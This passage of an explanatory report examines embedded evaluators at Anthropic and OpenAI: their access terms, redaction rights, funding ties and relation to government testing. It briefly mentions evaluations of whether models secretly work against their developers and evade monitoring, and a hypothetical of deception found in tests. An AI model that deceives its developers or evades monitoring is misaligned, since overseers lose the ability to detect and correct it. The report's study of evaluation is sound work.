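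By early December the powers had been in force for only four months, too short a time to know how readily the Commission would use them. A legal right to demand access is of little use if the office lacks the staff to exercise it. UK AISI has no such right, but it has so far shown more of what a government can learn about a model.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release. An *embedded* evaluator works inside the company and can also observe how it trains its models, uses them internally and responds to warning signs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give evaluators this kind of access in an essay on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise.

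Anthropic and OpenAI at first had a rather narrow idea of independence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over whole reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, according to one of Reuters' sources.

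A week later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had started work with "employee-like access". Under the terms reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute a redaction in public without revealing what it covers.

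METR is funded by donations and takes no money from Anthropic or any other AI company. Its public funders include UK AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Britain therefore already helps fund an evaluator that American companies give access to.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it may expand those rights after the review.

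The consulting company Accenture has a different financial relationship with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against embedding firms that do other significant business with the developer, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Their concern is reasonable, because an Accenture evaluator who delayed a profitable model could hurt colleagues whose job is to sell it.

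### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI named its first embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own agreement. The descriptions of their work come mainly from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
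| METR | How well models follow their developers' intentions, and how well OpenAI monitors them | Narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own tests of model behavior miss | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish what it finds |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of an agreement. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Those staff can use a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce writes that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

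OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact confidential information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found the same kind of deception in 2% of its tests of a released model and 20% of its tests of an internal one, the public, including customers and legislators, would learn only the 2% figure. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would get both figures and could press the company to act.

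Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI also covers what Apollo learns from conversations with employees. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish something an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as the system's logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential.

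Critics think these arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

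### How much the companies can hide

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation can't be truly independent if the company being investigated has the final say over much of it. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI, but the assessment's published terms support most of the article's description. A developer that chooses the evaluator, the topic and the people who may be interviewed can keep the evaluator away from an embarrassing problem without altering the report.

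Redactions are a separate problem, and in METR's experience they vary with the subject. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

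That study began before the embedding program and was separate from it. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other developers go faster and so increase the risks METR was worried about.

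His reason is plausible, and it would also have been convenient for a company with competitors. Readers can't tell how much each motive mattered. A government evaluator could read the withheld evidence under secrecy rules and say whether it supported METR's conclusions. The public still wouldn't see the evidence, but it would have a second opinion from an evaluator the company hadn't chosen.

### Adding to government or replacing it

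Supporters of private evaluators can point to their speed. METR's team was working in Anthropic's offices about a month after Amodei's promise, while the Center's request for more money was still pending in Congress in December. Private organizations don't have to follow federal pay limits or wait for an appropriation. Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest at least $400 million a year, about 40 times the Center's regular funding.

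METR's speed is weaker evidence than it looks because it reassigned existing staff. Private evaluators are short of specialists too. Mother Jones notes that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, and the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. If Accenture or a developer hires evaluators away from the Center, the country gains no capacity, and those evaluators then answer to a company.

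For now the two kinds of evaluator mostly do different work, so using both would cover more than using either alone. METR's team can examine training and see how Anthropic uses its models internally, which the Center can't easily do from outside. The Center can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers, and it can test a Chinese model whose developer wouldn't invite METR in.

The danger is that politicians will treat private evaluation as a reason not to fund public evaluation. The White House accord already relies on auditors that the companies hire, and OpenAI says its assessors help it meet its commitments under the accord. Logan Koepke of the civil rights and technology nonprofit Upturn asked the AP what role government testing would play if developers are encouraged to hire their own evaluators. A developer can let an embedded team's contract expire, and American law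 would not require it to invite another. The EU AI Office could still demand access to a model on the European market, but the Center would have to ask the developer for access.
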